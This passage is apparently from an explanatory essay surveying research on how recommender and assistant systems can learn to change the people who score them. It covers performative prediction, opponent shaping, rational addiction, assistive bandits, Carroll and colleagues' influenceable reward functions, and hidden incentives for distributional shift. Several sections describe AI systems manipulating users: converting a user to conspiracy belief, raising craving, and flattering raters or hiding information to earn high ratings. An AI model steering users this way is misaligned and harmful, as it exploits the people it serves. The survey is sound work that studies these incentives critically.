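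*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a review of the field, distinguishes two ways for a model to score well. *Learning* means fitting people as they are now, and *steering* means changing them so that the model scores better. According to *Performative Power* (2022), the distinction applies to optimization objectives in general, so it covers watch time as well as accuracy.

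Ordinary retraining only learns from the latest data, which it treats as fixed even though the previous model helped to produce them. The model can therefore steer people even though its training doesn't reward steering, as the feed does when it moves cooking fans from 60% to 62.5%. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data that such a model produces never contradict it. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining converges on a stable model with the worst possible score.

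Retraining doesn't always settle either. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does if people react weakly enough to changes in the model and the loss function is well behaved. *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) describes a simple case in which the model alternates between two extremes forever.

They also show how an optimizer can take people's reactions into account. Their algorithm splits the gradient into a direct part and a part that comes from the change in the data, much like the equation for dJ/dφ. It estimates the second part by comparing the data that successive versions of the model produced. The algorithm needs some assumptions about the statistical form of the data, but no theory of why people change. A company that ships new versions often and keeps its logs already has much of the necessary information.

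The basic theory of performative prediction also assumes that the same model always produces the same data. This is false for the viewer in the toy model, because what she does today depends on V and therefore on all her past visits. In *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model*, Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021) extend their method to populations that adapt gradually and whose behaviour depends partly on their earlier state.

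A company may also draw the wrong conclusions about people who don't use its service yet. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, consider a model that affects both an app's existing and potential users. In the worst case, the existing users' behaviour fulfils the model's predictions while the wider population's behaviour contradicts them. The researchers find that the more a model changes the world, the less its makers can learn from its data.

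### Shaping another learner

Researchers studying games between AI agents have found the same learning effect. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) starts from a *naive learner*, which improves its own policy as if the other player's policy were fixed. The paper's alternative, LOLA, assumes that the other player is about to take one naive learning step and accounts for how its own policy will affect that step. Researchers now call this *opponent shaping*.

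In the toy model, the person's next learning step is ΔV = α(r − V). An optimizer that looks one visit ahead would add this term to the direct effect:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial V}\;\alpha\,\frac{dr}{d\varphi}$$

For bait, the term is −6.9 × 0.2, or about −1.4, which is small next to the direct effect of +6.5, so bait still looks beneficial. One visit reveals only a fifth of what she will eventually learn, so an optimizer has to look much further ahead to predict that bait will drive her away.

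Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players either cooperate or defect. They get −1 each if both cooperate and −2 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets −3. Two naive learners ended up defecting almost all the time and averaged −1.99 each. When a LOLA agent played a naive learner, the LOLA agent averaged −1.28 and the naive learner −1.54. Two LOLA agents averaged −1.04 each, mostly because they learned tit-for-tat, which means cooperating at first and then copying the other player's last move.

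The naive learner therefore did better against an agent that shaped its learning than against another naive learner, although the shaper gained more. But both sides gain from cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Shaping could not benefit both in a game where one side's gain is the other's loss.

In these tests, LOLA had direct access to the other player's parameters, which no company has for its users. Foerster and colleagues also tried a version that had to infer the other agent's policy from its behaviour, in a game where two agents collect coloured coins and cooperate by leaving each other's colour alone. Agents picked up their own colour about 80% of the time when they had access to each other's parameters, and about 60% when they had to infer the policy.

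LOLA also depends on the assumption that the other player is naive. *COLA* (2022) calls LOLA's behaviour "arrogant" because a LOLA agent expects to shape the other player without having to adapt to being shaped in return. An optimizer that predicts people's reactions from past data could make the same mistake with users who have worked out what it is doing.

How much an optimizer can gain depends on how the other player learns. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (2019), by Deng, Schneider and Sivan, considers learners that mostly choose whatever has worked best on average so far. In one of its games, an optimizer that commits to a single strategy can't average more than 0 per round. If it changes strategy during the game, it can average about 1, because the learner relies on past results and reacts too late.

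The toy model allows a similar trick if the optimizer's score stops counting on a known date. The optimizer can offer honest clips until the last few visits and then switch to bait, which scores higher than honest clips for the first few visits after the switch. According to *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026), a more careful kind of learner removes nearly all of this extra gain. In hindsight, such a learner would have gained almost nothing by replacing one of its actions with another every time it used that action.

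### How speed decides who leads

In a *Stackelberg game*, one player (the leader) moves first and the other (the follower) makes its best response. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) shows that the side that updates less often leads, so a platform isn't necessarily the leader, even though it publishes the model that people react to. The faster side has time to settle on its best response before the slower side moves again, so the slower side can choose its move with that response in mind.

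In their example, drivers for a ride-sharing service all log off at once. The pricing algorithm reacts to the apparent shortage by raising fares, and the drivers then log back on. The drivers can lead because the algorithm reacts much faster than they do.

By this standard, a feed that updates within minutes follows its users' slowly changing tastes, while a company that releases a new chatbot every few months leads its users. But leading helps only someone who considers how the other side will respond. Zrnic and colleagues assume that people eventually do about as well as if they had chosen the best fixed action, taking into account how the platform would respond to it. The viewer in the toy model doesn't consider how the feed will respond, so being slow doesn't help her. She would be leading in the relevant sense if she skipped a clip she would enjoy because she didn't want a whole feed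 of them.

Both sides can benefit when people lead. In one of Zrnic's examples, a platform predicts an outcome from data that people can alter, within a limit, to get a higher prediction. With a limit of 2 and a true relationship of strength 1, people raise their average prediction by 0.5 if they lead and by 0.4 if the platform leads. The alterations add 0.25 to the platform's loss when people lead, compared with 0.4 when the platform leads. These results come from classic prediction problems such as scoring applicants, and it isn't clear that they carry over to entertainment or companionship.

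Speed also affects what an optimizer can measure. In Zrnic and colleagues' method for a slow platform, the platform deploys a slightly altered model, lets people adapt, and then records the loss. In the bait example, this method would measure the long-run score of 4.3. A platform that updated after every visit would record the initial 9.7 and add more bait. When the score later fell, the platform might attribute the drop to a change in the viewer's tastes.

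### A person who looks ahead

The person in the toy model doesn't consider how today's visit will affect her next month. In *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, Becker and Murphy (1988) instead model a person who foresees all such effects and makes a consistent plan. They apply the theory to heroin and cigarettes, but also to television, music, work and religion.

In Becker and Murphy's model, consumption builds up a stock of past use, which slowly fades and affects how much the person enjoys consuming now. She weighs the benefit of consuming against the *full price*, which is the market price plus the value of any future harm, so even a free app can have a high full price. They count her as potentially addicted if consuming more now leads her to consume more later. This happens when a larger stock raises the appeal of consuming by more than it raises the full price. Impatient people are more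 susceptible to harmful addictions because they give less weight to future harm.

Strong addictions have a tipping point. Suppose the stock loses a tenth of its size each year and stands at 20 when someone uses a service for 2 hours a day. Her use adds 2 units a year and fading removes 2, so the stock stays at 20. If each extra unit of stock makes her use the service for another 0.12 hours a day, then at a stock of 21 she uses it for 2.12 hours, more than the 2.10 needed to keep the stock at 21, so her use keeps growing. At a stock of 19, she uses it for 1.88 hours, less than the 1.90 needed, and she gradually gives it up. Becker and Murphy use this to explain how a temporary shock such as a divorce can start a lasting addiction. It would also mean that a brief push from an optimizer at the right time could have a permanent effect.

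A person with foresight would also react to what she expects the service to do. If she knew that bait was coming, she would use the service less now to avoid building a habit she would regret. There is some evidence that people look ahead like this. *Is Addiction "Rational"?* finds that earlier tests of the theory were fragile, but its own test shows that cigarette consumption falls after a state announces a tax increase and before the increase takes effect.

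The evidence from social media is less favourable. In the experiment reported in *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021), participants learned three weeks in advance whether they would be paid to cut their use. Someone who understood her own habit would have started cutting back early to make the paid weeks easier. The paper concludes that people are inattentive to habit formation.

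Participants were also willing to pay an average of $4.20 for three more weeks of an app that enforced their own time limits. Someone who always stopped when she planned to would have no use for such an app. Allcott and colleagues estimate that participants would use social media 31% less if they had no self-control problems.

This matters for policy because, in Becker and Murphy's theory, people have already taken the harm to themselves into account, so governments should regulate addictive goods only for the sake of others. But even a perfect planner, who can look up the price of cigarettes, would struggle to account for the harm from an optimizer because she can't see how a feed will behave after its next hundred updates.

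### A person who tires of the service or loses trust

Repetition can also weaken a reward. Suppose the same clips that once gave the viewer a reward of 1 now give her only 0.5. V falls to 0.5 and use drops from 65% to 29%. An optimizer that accounted for this might offer more variety or space out her visits, which could also suit her.

But if κ doubles while the reward halves, as it might in someone who has become sensitized, κV is still 1 and use stays at 65%. The log is the same as before, even though she gets half as much reward from each visit.

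A viewer who learns more from disappointments than from pleasant surprises loses trust faster, so bait backfires sooner. If her α is 0.5 for negative errors, the score with bait falls below the score without it after two visits, compared with four for the original viewer. Winning her back also takes longer. With V at 0.5, she opens the service in only 29% of her free moments, so if the company removes the bait, she will take a while to find out. An optimizer with a short horizon would miss most of this loss.

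### An optimizer scored on the person's own reward

An optimizer can also benefit a person by shaping what she learns. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell et al., 2019) describes a robot that helps a person who is still finding out what she likes. A *bandit* is a problem in which someone repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs, like a row of slot machines. In each round, the person suggests an option, but the robot decides which one to take. She then sees the robot's choice and receives its reward. The robot tries to maximize her total reward, but it sees only her suggestions, not the rewards.

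If the person already knows what she likes and makes only occasional mistakes, the robot can do well by picking whatever she has suggested most often. Recommenders that treat frequent choices as preferences make a similar assumption. Chan and colleagues prove that this strategy can fail permanently if she is still learning.

Suppose one option always gives a reward of 0.5, and another, which she has never tried, has a 70% chance of giving 1 each round and otherwise gives 0. If she gets 0 on her first try at the new option, which happens 30% of the time, she goes back to the safe one. The robot sees her keep choosing the safe option and infers that she prefers it. Neither of them tries the better option again, so from then on she receives 0.2 less per round, on average, than it would have given her.

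The robot can prevent this by occasionally picking each option for her, less and less often over time. If she most often suggests the option with the best average so far, the two of them will eventually settle on the one that is really best.

Chan and colleagues also trained robots on simulated people in a 50-round game with four options, each of which paid 0 or 1. The table shows how the robot changed the person's total reward compared with when the person played alone.

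| How the simulated person chooses | Robot with the right model of her | Robot that assumes she already knows what she likes |
|---|---|---|
| Usually takes the best option so far | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Stays after a win, switches after a loss | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Chooses each option according to the chance that it is best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours options that might be good | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Plans almost perfectly | −0.71 | −1.50 |

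The robot helped most when the person stayed after a win and switched after a loss. This is a poor strategy for someone playing alone, but each choice reveals to the robot whether the last reward was 0 or 1. The near-perfect planner had little to gain from help and did slightly worse with it because the robot's training was imperfect.

When Chan and colleagues made the robot choose between acting and letting the person act, it learned to try out the options first so that the person could learn about them, then watch her choose, and finally pick what seemed to be her favourite. A robot trained on people who already knew what they liked skipped the first phase. That phase is a form of influence, since it is meant to change what the person expects from the options, but it serves her because the robot's score is her own reward.

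It may be harder to guide a learner away from bad options than towards a particular one. *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* (Banihashem, Singla and colleagues, 2022) studies a designer who changes an AI agent's rewards to change its behaviour. An attacker who wants the agent to follow one specific policy can find a good approximate solution efficiently. A designer who wants the agent to avoid certain actions and still do well faces a problem that is NP-hard even to approximate, so probably no efficient method works in every case. This difficulty disappears if the agent's actions don't affect which situations it faces next. The hardness result also describes the worst case, so simpler search methods may still be good enough.

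Chan and colleagues tested their robots only on simulated people, whose true preferences never changed. Their robot also relies on the person's choices to infer what she has found rewarding. If a high κ drives those choices instead, the robot will keep giving her an option that she wants more but enjoys less, even though its objective is to maximize her reward.

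## When an objective rewards changing the person

Chan and colleagues' robot had a clear goal because its simulated person always liked the same things. If a system can change what a person likes, "maximize her reward" no longer has a single meaning. Suppose Alice tells an AI assistant to refuse her future requests for unhealthy food, then later asks it to forget that and order her a burger. An assistant trained to maximize her future satisfaction might learn to soothe her worries about her health, because that satisfies her more than constant encouragement to eat well. Alice would end up truly satisfied, but this outcome might have horrified her when she made the first request. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, use this case to introduce a model in which a system's actions can change the person who judges them.

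### A decision process in which the person changes

The standard model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, has a single reward function. Carroll and colleagues replace it with a family of them and call the result a *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*:

$$M = \langle S, \Theta, A, T, R_\theta \rangle$$

S is the set of states of the outside world, and A is the set of actions the system can take. Θ is the set of *cognitive states* the person can be in. A cognitive state, θ, includes everything that affects how she evaluates outcomes, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. T gives the probability of each next world and cognitive state, given the current ones and the system's action. Each θ has its own reward function, R<sub>θ</sub>, which can score any action, including one the system takes while she is in a different cognitive state.

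A policy may be best according to one θ and bad according to another. If no policy is best according to every θ the person could reach, Carroll and colleagues call the situation *normatively ambiguous*. Their main example is Bob, whose AI system can either show him conspiracy content or do nothing. Seeing the content turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he changes back if the system then does nothing.

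| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Score from ordinary Bob | +10 | −100 |
| Score from conspiracy-theorist Bob | −100 | +100 |

Ordinary Bob wants the system never to show him this content, even if he were to become a conspiracy theorist, but conspiracy-theorist Bob always wants to see it.

A system has to combine these scores somehow. The *real-time* objective lets the person score each step according to the cognitive state she is in at that step:

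$$J = R_{\theta_0}(s_0, a_0) + R_{\theta_1}(s_1, a_1) + \dots + R_{\theta_{H-1}}(s_{H-1}, a_{H-1})$$

H is the horizon. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning implicitly use this objective, because every click comes from the user as she is at that moment.

Showing Bob the content scores −100 on the first step and 100 on each later step, while doing nothing scores 10 per step. Doing nothing therefore scores higher over one step (10 against −100) and over two (20 against 0). Over three steps, showing him the content scores 100 against 30, so the best policy is to convert him.

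### When influence becomes optimal

People's preferences also change without any AI system, so a definition of influence needs a baseline. Carroll and colleagues use an *inaction policy*, under which the system always does nothing, and call the way θ then develops its *natural evolution*. A policy influences the person if it gives a different probability distribution over the sequence of her cognitive states. An objective creates an influence incentive if this is true of every optimal policy π*:

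$$P(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi^*) \neq P(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi_{\text{inaction}})$$

If even one optimal policy leaves her natural evolution as it was, there is no influence incentive.

The definition covers both harmful and harmless influence. It also depends on what counts as inaction, which is unclear for a feed. Inaction could mean no app at all, or an app that shows the most upvoted posts. Carroll and colleagues use something like the second in one example and admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary.

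Their Theorem 1 gives a general condition under which a real-time score favours influence. It covers a finite, deterministic process with two cognitive states, where a particular action moves the person from the original state to the changed one and she can never go back. Let $\bar r$ be the average reward per step in the very long run. If, for some positive ε,

$$\bar r_{\text{changed}} - \bar r_{\text{unchanged}} > \varepsilon$$

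where the second term is the best average possible without changing her, then the real-time objective creates an influence incentive once the horizon is long enough.

The proof works because the system loses a limited amount by changing her, while the gain keeps growing. Suppose the system loses 500 points by changing her and then gains 0.5 points more per step than it otherwise could. After 1,000 further steps it has made up the loss, and with any longer horizon every optimal policy changes her. The theorem doesn't cover Bob because he can change back, but the arithmetic is similar.

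The theorem compares scores given by two versions of a person, and a higher score from the changed version doesn't mean she is better off. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example in which both versions prefer inaction to influence. The original version gives inaction 5 and influence 0, and the changed version gives them 25 and 20. Over three steps, constant inaction scores 15, while influencing her twice and then stopping scores 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The plan that influences her is optimal because the changed version gives both actions higher scores.

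### Why no horizon is safe

Researchers have disagreed about whether a short horizon prevents unwanted influence. Carroll and colleagues explain the disagreement by separating several effects of the horizon.

A system can't learn a plan that takes longer than its horizon. A longer horizon therefore makes more kinds of influence possible, from teaching someone a difficult subject to gradually manipulating her tastes. It also gives the system more time to make up the reward it loses while changing her, as it did with Bob.

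But optimizing over a short horizon can miss the harm that influence does later. Clickbait gets a better immediate response than ordinary news, then leaves the user disillusioned with everything the feed recommends. A system that optimizes only the next response will show clickbait, while one with a longer horizon will mostly avoid it, though it may still show clickbait on the last step, when there are no later responses to harm. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

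These effects can combine. In another of their examples, influencing the person loses 10 points in each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, dropping by one point each step. Inaction earns 1 point per step. Influence is the best policy only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. An engineer who found the problem at 10 steps could fix it by shortening or lengthening the horizon, but either change might make some other kind of influence optimal.

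It can also be hard to tell what a system's horizon is. A recommender that picks each video by how long it expects the whole session to last may look short-sighted because it chooses one video at a time, even though the session's length depends on the videos that come later. Carroll and colleagues show that if a company keeps retraining such a system on the results of its own choices, and its predictions are accurate enough, it converges on the same policy as full reinforcement learning. They add that real recommenders may fall well short of this, because good predictions are hard to get and users keep changing for other reasons.

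### Incentives that training hides or reveals

An incentive can exist without affecting what a system learns. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call an incentive *present* if a behaviour would improve the system's performance. It is *revealed* if the system would learn the behaviour given enough capacity and training, and *hidden* if it would not. It is *pursued* if the system actually behaves that way.

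Krueger and colleagues tested this with a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting adds half a point to the present reward but takes a full point off the next one. The agent therefore averages −0.5 if it always defects and 0 if it always cooperates. They trained the agent only on its present reward, so it should have learned to defect, and with ordinary training it almost always did.

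They then added an outer training loop, which trained many agents in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, agents often learned to cooperate, even though the reward for each move hadn't changed. Agents that happened to cooperate tended to do better when the outer loop compared them, so their parameters spread. Even without an outer loop, a version of Q-learning that also ignored future rewards cooperated 80% to 90% of the time in three of the five runs the paper shows.

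Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender whose readers became more interested in any topic it showed them and used the service less if they disliked the top article. An outer loop that selected among 20 recommenders for accuracy produced accurate ones faster than ordinary training did, but it also changed readers' interests faster and further. The greater change occurred only among fairly accurate recommenders. Below 60% accuracy, readers changed less with the outer loop than with ordinary training. The researchers built the simulated readers to change, so the result is about training methods and doesn't show how real readers respond.

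Companies run something like an outer loop when they test several versions of a product and keep the one that retains the most users. Even if each version trains only on immediate reactions, the company could end up keeping one that changes its users in a profitable way. Krueger and colleagues did not study such tests. The effect would probably depend on how long each test ran, and it might also depend on whether each version kept the same users throughout. In the prisoner's dilemma, moving agents between copies of the environment mostly removed the problem, because an agent no longer benefited from its own earlier moves, but this did not work in the news simulation.

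### Eight ways to score a changing person

If no horizon is safe, the designer could instead change whose evaluation counts. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, partly using a case they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In it, a character named Derek has the greatest ambition of being a poet, although he knows it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to, and once he became a poet he would hate it.

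The table shows what an optimal policy does for each man if Bob starts out as ordinary Bob and every objective except the myopic one has a horizon of at least three steps.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person at each step | Converts him | Leaves him alone |
| Final | The person at the end | Converts him | Makes him a poet |
| Initial | The person at the start | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet |
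| Natural shifts | The person as she would have been without the system | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet |
| Constrained real-time | The person at each step, but the system must leave her natural evolution unchanged | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic | The person now, for one step only | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet |
| Privileged | One version of the person, chosen by the designer | Depends on the version | Depends on the version |
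| ParetoUD | Every version she could become | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

The final-reward objective judges outcomes by the values a person ends up with and ignores the values they held earlier. This is appealing because people often judge better in hindsight. But even with a single step, the objective favours converting Bob, because he will rate the conversion at 100 once his values have changed. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles this objective, since people rate a reply after reading it. A reply can therefore score well by flattering the reader or hiding information from them.

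A system that scores everything by a person's initial preferences may keep her from changing for the better, even though this objective seems to remove any reason to change those preferences. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Charlie, who endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought when he starts using a therapy chatbot. A chatbot that optimizes for his initial preferences might encourage those patterns even if he would otherwise have come to question them. The system can also change a person while ignoring how she feels about the result. In another example, Derek initially approves of becoming a poet, so the system keeps him writing poetry, although as a poet he scores every step at −10.

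The natural-shifts objective lets preferences develop as they would have anyway, but it doesn't reward helping the person do better than that, and it doesn't save Derek. The constrained objective saves him by forbidding any influence, which leaves inaction as the only option in most of Carroll and colleagues' examples. The myopic objective has the clickbait problem and makes systems less capable.

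A privileged objective works well if the designer picks the right version of the person. Some philosophers would pick an ideal version who knows everything relevant and judges calmly, but she is hypothetical, so no system can consult her. Picking a version also doesn't ensure that the person ends up like it. For example, if the designer picks the ambitious version of Derek, he ends up as the unhappy version.

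Carroll and colleagues propose ParetoUD, which allows a policy only if every version of the person rates it at least as highly as inaction. Among those policies, it picks one that can't be improved for any version without making it worse for another. Suppose Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which is better, but both prefer either career to staying stuck, so the system may encourage one. When a person's possible selves disagree more sharply, inaction is often the only policy allowed. Carroll and colleagues suggest that it may then be worth asking whether to build the system at all.

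"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" concludes that each of the eight objectives it compares either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be much use. Its examples are tiny and deliberately constructed, so they show that each objective can fail but not how often it would fail in a real product.

### Incentive, capability and intention

A system may change people as a side effect of raising its score, or it may raise its score by changing them. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) separates these cases using a *causal influence diagram*, which has an arrow from each variable to whatever it directly affects. For a feed scored on clicks, one path runs from the posts it shows through the user's opinions to her clicks. The feed can have an *instrumental control incentive* over her opinions only if such a path exists.

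The formal definition uses a hypothetical case in which the feed shows its usual posts, but the user has the opinions that some other posts would have given her. The feed has a control incentive over her opinions if, under every optimal policy, her expected clicks would be different in this case. It has no control incentive over the opinions she held beforehand because, although they also affect her clicks, no post can change them.

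Diagrams alone cannot prove that an incentive exists. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) point out that a path in the diagram makes an incentive possible, while the lack of a path rules it out. For example, an agent that already gets the maximum reward in every state gains nothing by tampering with its reward function, even if a path would allow it. Diagrams also don't show how strong an incentive is.

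Carroll and colleagues' definition of an influence incentive is broader than that of a control incentive because it includes side effects. Suppose a feed's score depended only on how random its recommendations were. Random recommendations would probably change people's tastes, so the feed would have an influence incentive, but it would have no control incentive over those tastes because they don't affect the score. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) tries to remove control incentives over "delicate" parts of the world, but people could still change as a side effect.

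Neither kind of incentive implies that a system is able to change people or intends to. Suppose lonely viewers watch more, so a feed would score higher if its viewers became lonelier. That incentive would exist even if the feed chose videos at random. The feed is capable of making viewers lonelier if it can find and carry out a policy that does so. Intention is harder to establish. One test is whether the feed would still choose the same videos if loneliness had no effect on its score. If it would, the feed may still make viewers lonelier, but only as a side effect.

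### Raising the gain on wanting

Carroll and colleagues mention addictive use only as a hypothetical example, in which a company lengthens its recommender's horizon to get rid of clickbait and the recommender can then learn to increase its reward by making users addicted. Their framework can also include the model of a viewer who decides whether to open a feed. This is an extrapolation from their work, and it requires treating three quantities as parts of her cognitive state θ: her learned value for the feed (V), the gain that turns learned value into wanting (κ), and the value she places on doing something else (U).

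In that model, her chance of opening the feed, P, rises with κV − U, and β sets how sharply. If the optimizer's score is the number of visits, small changes in κ and U affect it as follows:

$$\frac{\partial P}{\partial \kappa} = \beta P(1-P)\,V \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial P}{\partial U} = -\beta P(1-P)$$

Lowering U always raises the score. Raising κ raises it when V is positive, but if she has learned to dislike the feed, raising κ makes her less likely to open it. The effect is greatest for people who open the feed about half the time, so an optimizer scored on visits would gain most from changing people who are still undecided. For the same V, a small increase in κ adds about six times as many visits from someone who opens the feed 65% of the time as from someone who opens it 96% of the time.

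Changing her increases her total visits only if the change lasts long enough to make up for any visits lost in producing it. Suppose a campaign of notifications raises κ from 1 to 1.5 but annoys her so much at first that she skips ten visits. Her chance of opening the feed then rises from 65% to 89%, so the optimizer recovers the ten visits after about 41 free moments. If that increase instead shrank by a tenth with each free moment, it would add at most about 2.5 visits in total, and the optimizer would never recover the ten it lost. A change that lasted as long as drug sensitization, which can persist for years, could make up for such a loss. There is much less evidence that anything on a screen can raise κ for that long.

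A long horizon discourages bait, which drives the viewer away, but it would give full weight to the months of extra visits that a higher κ produces. A company that lengthened the horizon to get rid of bait could therefore make increasing craving more profitable.

A rise in the gain κ resembles the case where both versions of a person object to influence but the changed one rates everything more highly. A viewer whose κ has risen might still say the next morning that she would rather have slept. If the system's score reflected that judgment, raising κ would lower the score. A score based on visits goes up instead, because she wants the feed more, whatever she thinks of it.

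Putting these quantities into θ also reveals two problems. The first is that any feed people enjoy will raise V compared with showing them nothing. If inaction means showing nothing, even a harmless comedy app has an influence incentive, so the definition can't be used to test for addictive design. The second is that U depends partly on things outside the person. If her friends stop phoning because they now post instead, her circumstances have changed, but the way she evaluates them may not have. An auditor who looked only for changes in her preferences would miss this, although it has the same effect on her visits as a change in preferences would.

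Everitt and colleagues count taking pleasure-giving drugs as a real case of reward tampering, along with experiments in which rats pressed a lever to activate electrodes in their own brains. In these cases, the person or the rat changes its own reward. An optimizer that raised a viewer's κ would be tampering with the viewer, because she is the source of its score.

### When a change of values is legitimate

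Carroll and colleagues give a second example with the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. She doesn't want nudges when she is tired, but when she is energized she wants the trainer to nudge her, even at times when she is tired. Many people would approve of nudging Diana but not of converting Bob. A rule based only on the states, actions and scores has to treat the two cases alike, so the difference in approval must come from something the model leaves out.

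Changing Bob's scores may not fix real-time scoring. If ordinary Bob really dreads a life of conspiracy theories, he should arguably rate the first step far below −100, and lower still the longer that life would last. But the conspiracy theorist could then raise his own scores, and there is no obvious point at which the two would stop. Adding up their scores also assumes that 100 means the same to both of them.

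Philosophers have long disagreed about whose evaluation should count when a person changes. Carroll and colleagues compare the initial-reward objective to Parfit's *present-aim theory*, in which a person should act on the aims she has now. Under the rival *self-interest theory*, she should do what will be best for her in the long run. Parfit doubted that anyone could judge a whole life from outside time, since every judgement is made at some moment in it. Richard Pettigrew proposes a weighted average of the utilities of a person's different selves. Carroll and colleagues consider this real progress, but it still requires a way to set the weights, and a person who reconsidered them at every decision could end up with inconsistent plans. Others, including L. A. Paul and Agnes Callard, argue that decisions that change the self have no rational basis.

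The debate about nudging offers more practical tests. Paul and Cass Sunstein hold that a nudge is legitimate if it leaves people better off as they themselves judge afterwards. Pettigrew objects that the nudge may have changed how they judge, and would require them to approve of the nudge both before and after it. Bob's conversion passes only the first test. ParetoUD extends Pettigrew's test to whole policies.

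Requiring approval beforehand could rule out worthwhile education. A seven-year-old who hates her first piano lessons would not have approved of them, though she may be glad of them at thirty. Pettigrew's version is less strict than it sounds, because it depends on an overall judgement that gives some weight to what the person values at other times. Tired Diana might well approve of the trainer if someone asked her about her life as a whole. Therapy is often easier to justify, since clients usually come because they want to change, even if they dislike some of the sessions.

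How the change comes about also matters. Krueger and colleagues don't want to prevent changes in people's preferences that result from good arguments or evidence. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of the difference between learning what someone should want and deciding it for her. A child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and will adopt whatever goal the parent names. Being a banker brings a reward of 10 and being a doctor brings 1. If both parents would give the same answer, the child learns something by asking. But if she already knows that her mother will say "banker" and her father "doctor", she chooses the answer by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process *riggable*.

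A chatbot that steers a conversation and then asks the user what she wants is in much the same position as the child. It can lead her to ask for whatever is easiest to provide. A ban on all influence would be too strict, because good teachers also change what their pupils value. But they usually give reasons that pupils can examine and later reject, and they don't succeed simply because their pupils have become easier to please.

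By this standard, raising someone's κ is easier to condemn than converting Bob. Raising κ gives her no reason to value the feed more, and it can increase her use without changing how much she expects to enjoy it. She may object as strongly afterwards as she would have before. The harder cases are those like Alice's, where the person changes her mind, sincerely prefers the result, and would defend it.

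## What AI systems trained on user responses have learned to do

What an AI system learns from people depends first on what its response signal measures. *What you reward is what you learn* (2026) describes a robot that talked to people in a public place and learned by trial and error how fast to speak and how much detail to give. It settled on a normal pace with either short or detailed answers when rewarded by users' ratings, and on a normal pace with short answers when rewarded for a clean end to the conversation. When rewarded for conversations of at least two turns, it favoured either slow speech with short answers or fast speech with detailed ones, although the fast, detailed style never led to a clean ending.

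### Longer sessions, lower welfare

A company that wants to please its users can still go wrong if it relies on engagement to judge what they want. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare such a company to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after a guest empties it. The guest may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away.

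Their model splits the user in two. *System 1* is impulsive, and *system 2* looks ahead. Only system 2's judgement counts as the user's welfare. After each item in a feed, there is a probability p that system 1 carries her straight on to the next one. Otherwise system 2 decides whether to stay. Each item is worth $\bar v$ to system 2 on average until she has had enough, and after each item there is a probability q that she still wants more. Every item also costs her W, the value of whatever else she could be doing. The expected session length T and welfare S are

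$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p} \qquad\qquad S = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

In both equations, the first term covers the items she wanted and the second covers those she watched after she had had enough. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the *moreishness* of the content. If S would be negative, system 2 keeps her from opening the app.

Suppose $\bar v$ is 2 and W is 1.

| Feed | Items per session | Welfare |
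|---|---|---|
| q = 0.9, p = 0 | 10 | 10 |
| q = 0.9, p = 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| q = 0.9, p = 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| q = 0.9, p = 10/11 | 20 | 0 |
| q = 0.95, p = 0 | 20 | 20 |

The last two feeds produce the same average session length, but one is worth 20 to the user and the other is worth nothing. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a company can vary only moreishness, the setting with the longest sessions always leaves the user with zero welfare. If the company makes the feed any more moreish, she quits, so the company would see engagement climb steadily and then drop to zero.

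A clip that is hard to turn off may also be better, so moreish content isn't always bad. If $\bar v$ in this example rose from 2 towards 3 as p rose from 0 towards 1, welfare would increase until p reached about 0.68 and then fall.

The user's preferences never change in this model, and the feed exploits a conflict she already has. Moreishness, p, resembles a high gain κ in that both raise use without raising what she gets from it, but p is a property of the content and κ is a property of her own state. Kleinberg and colleagues leave out how past consumption changes later wants, which is the main concern of models of addiction.

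### What Twitter users said they wanted

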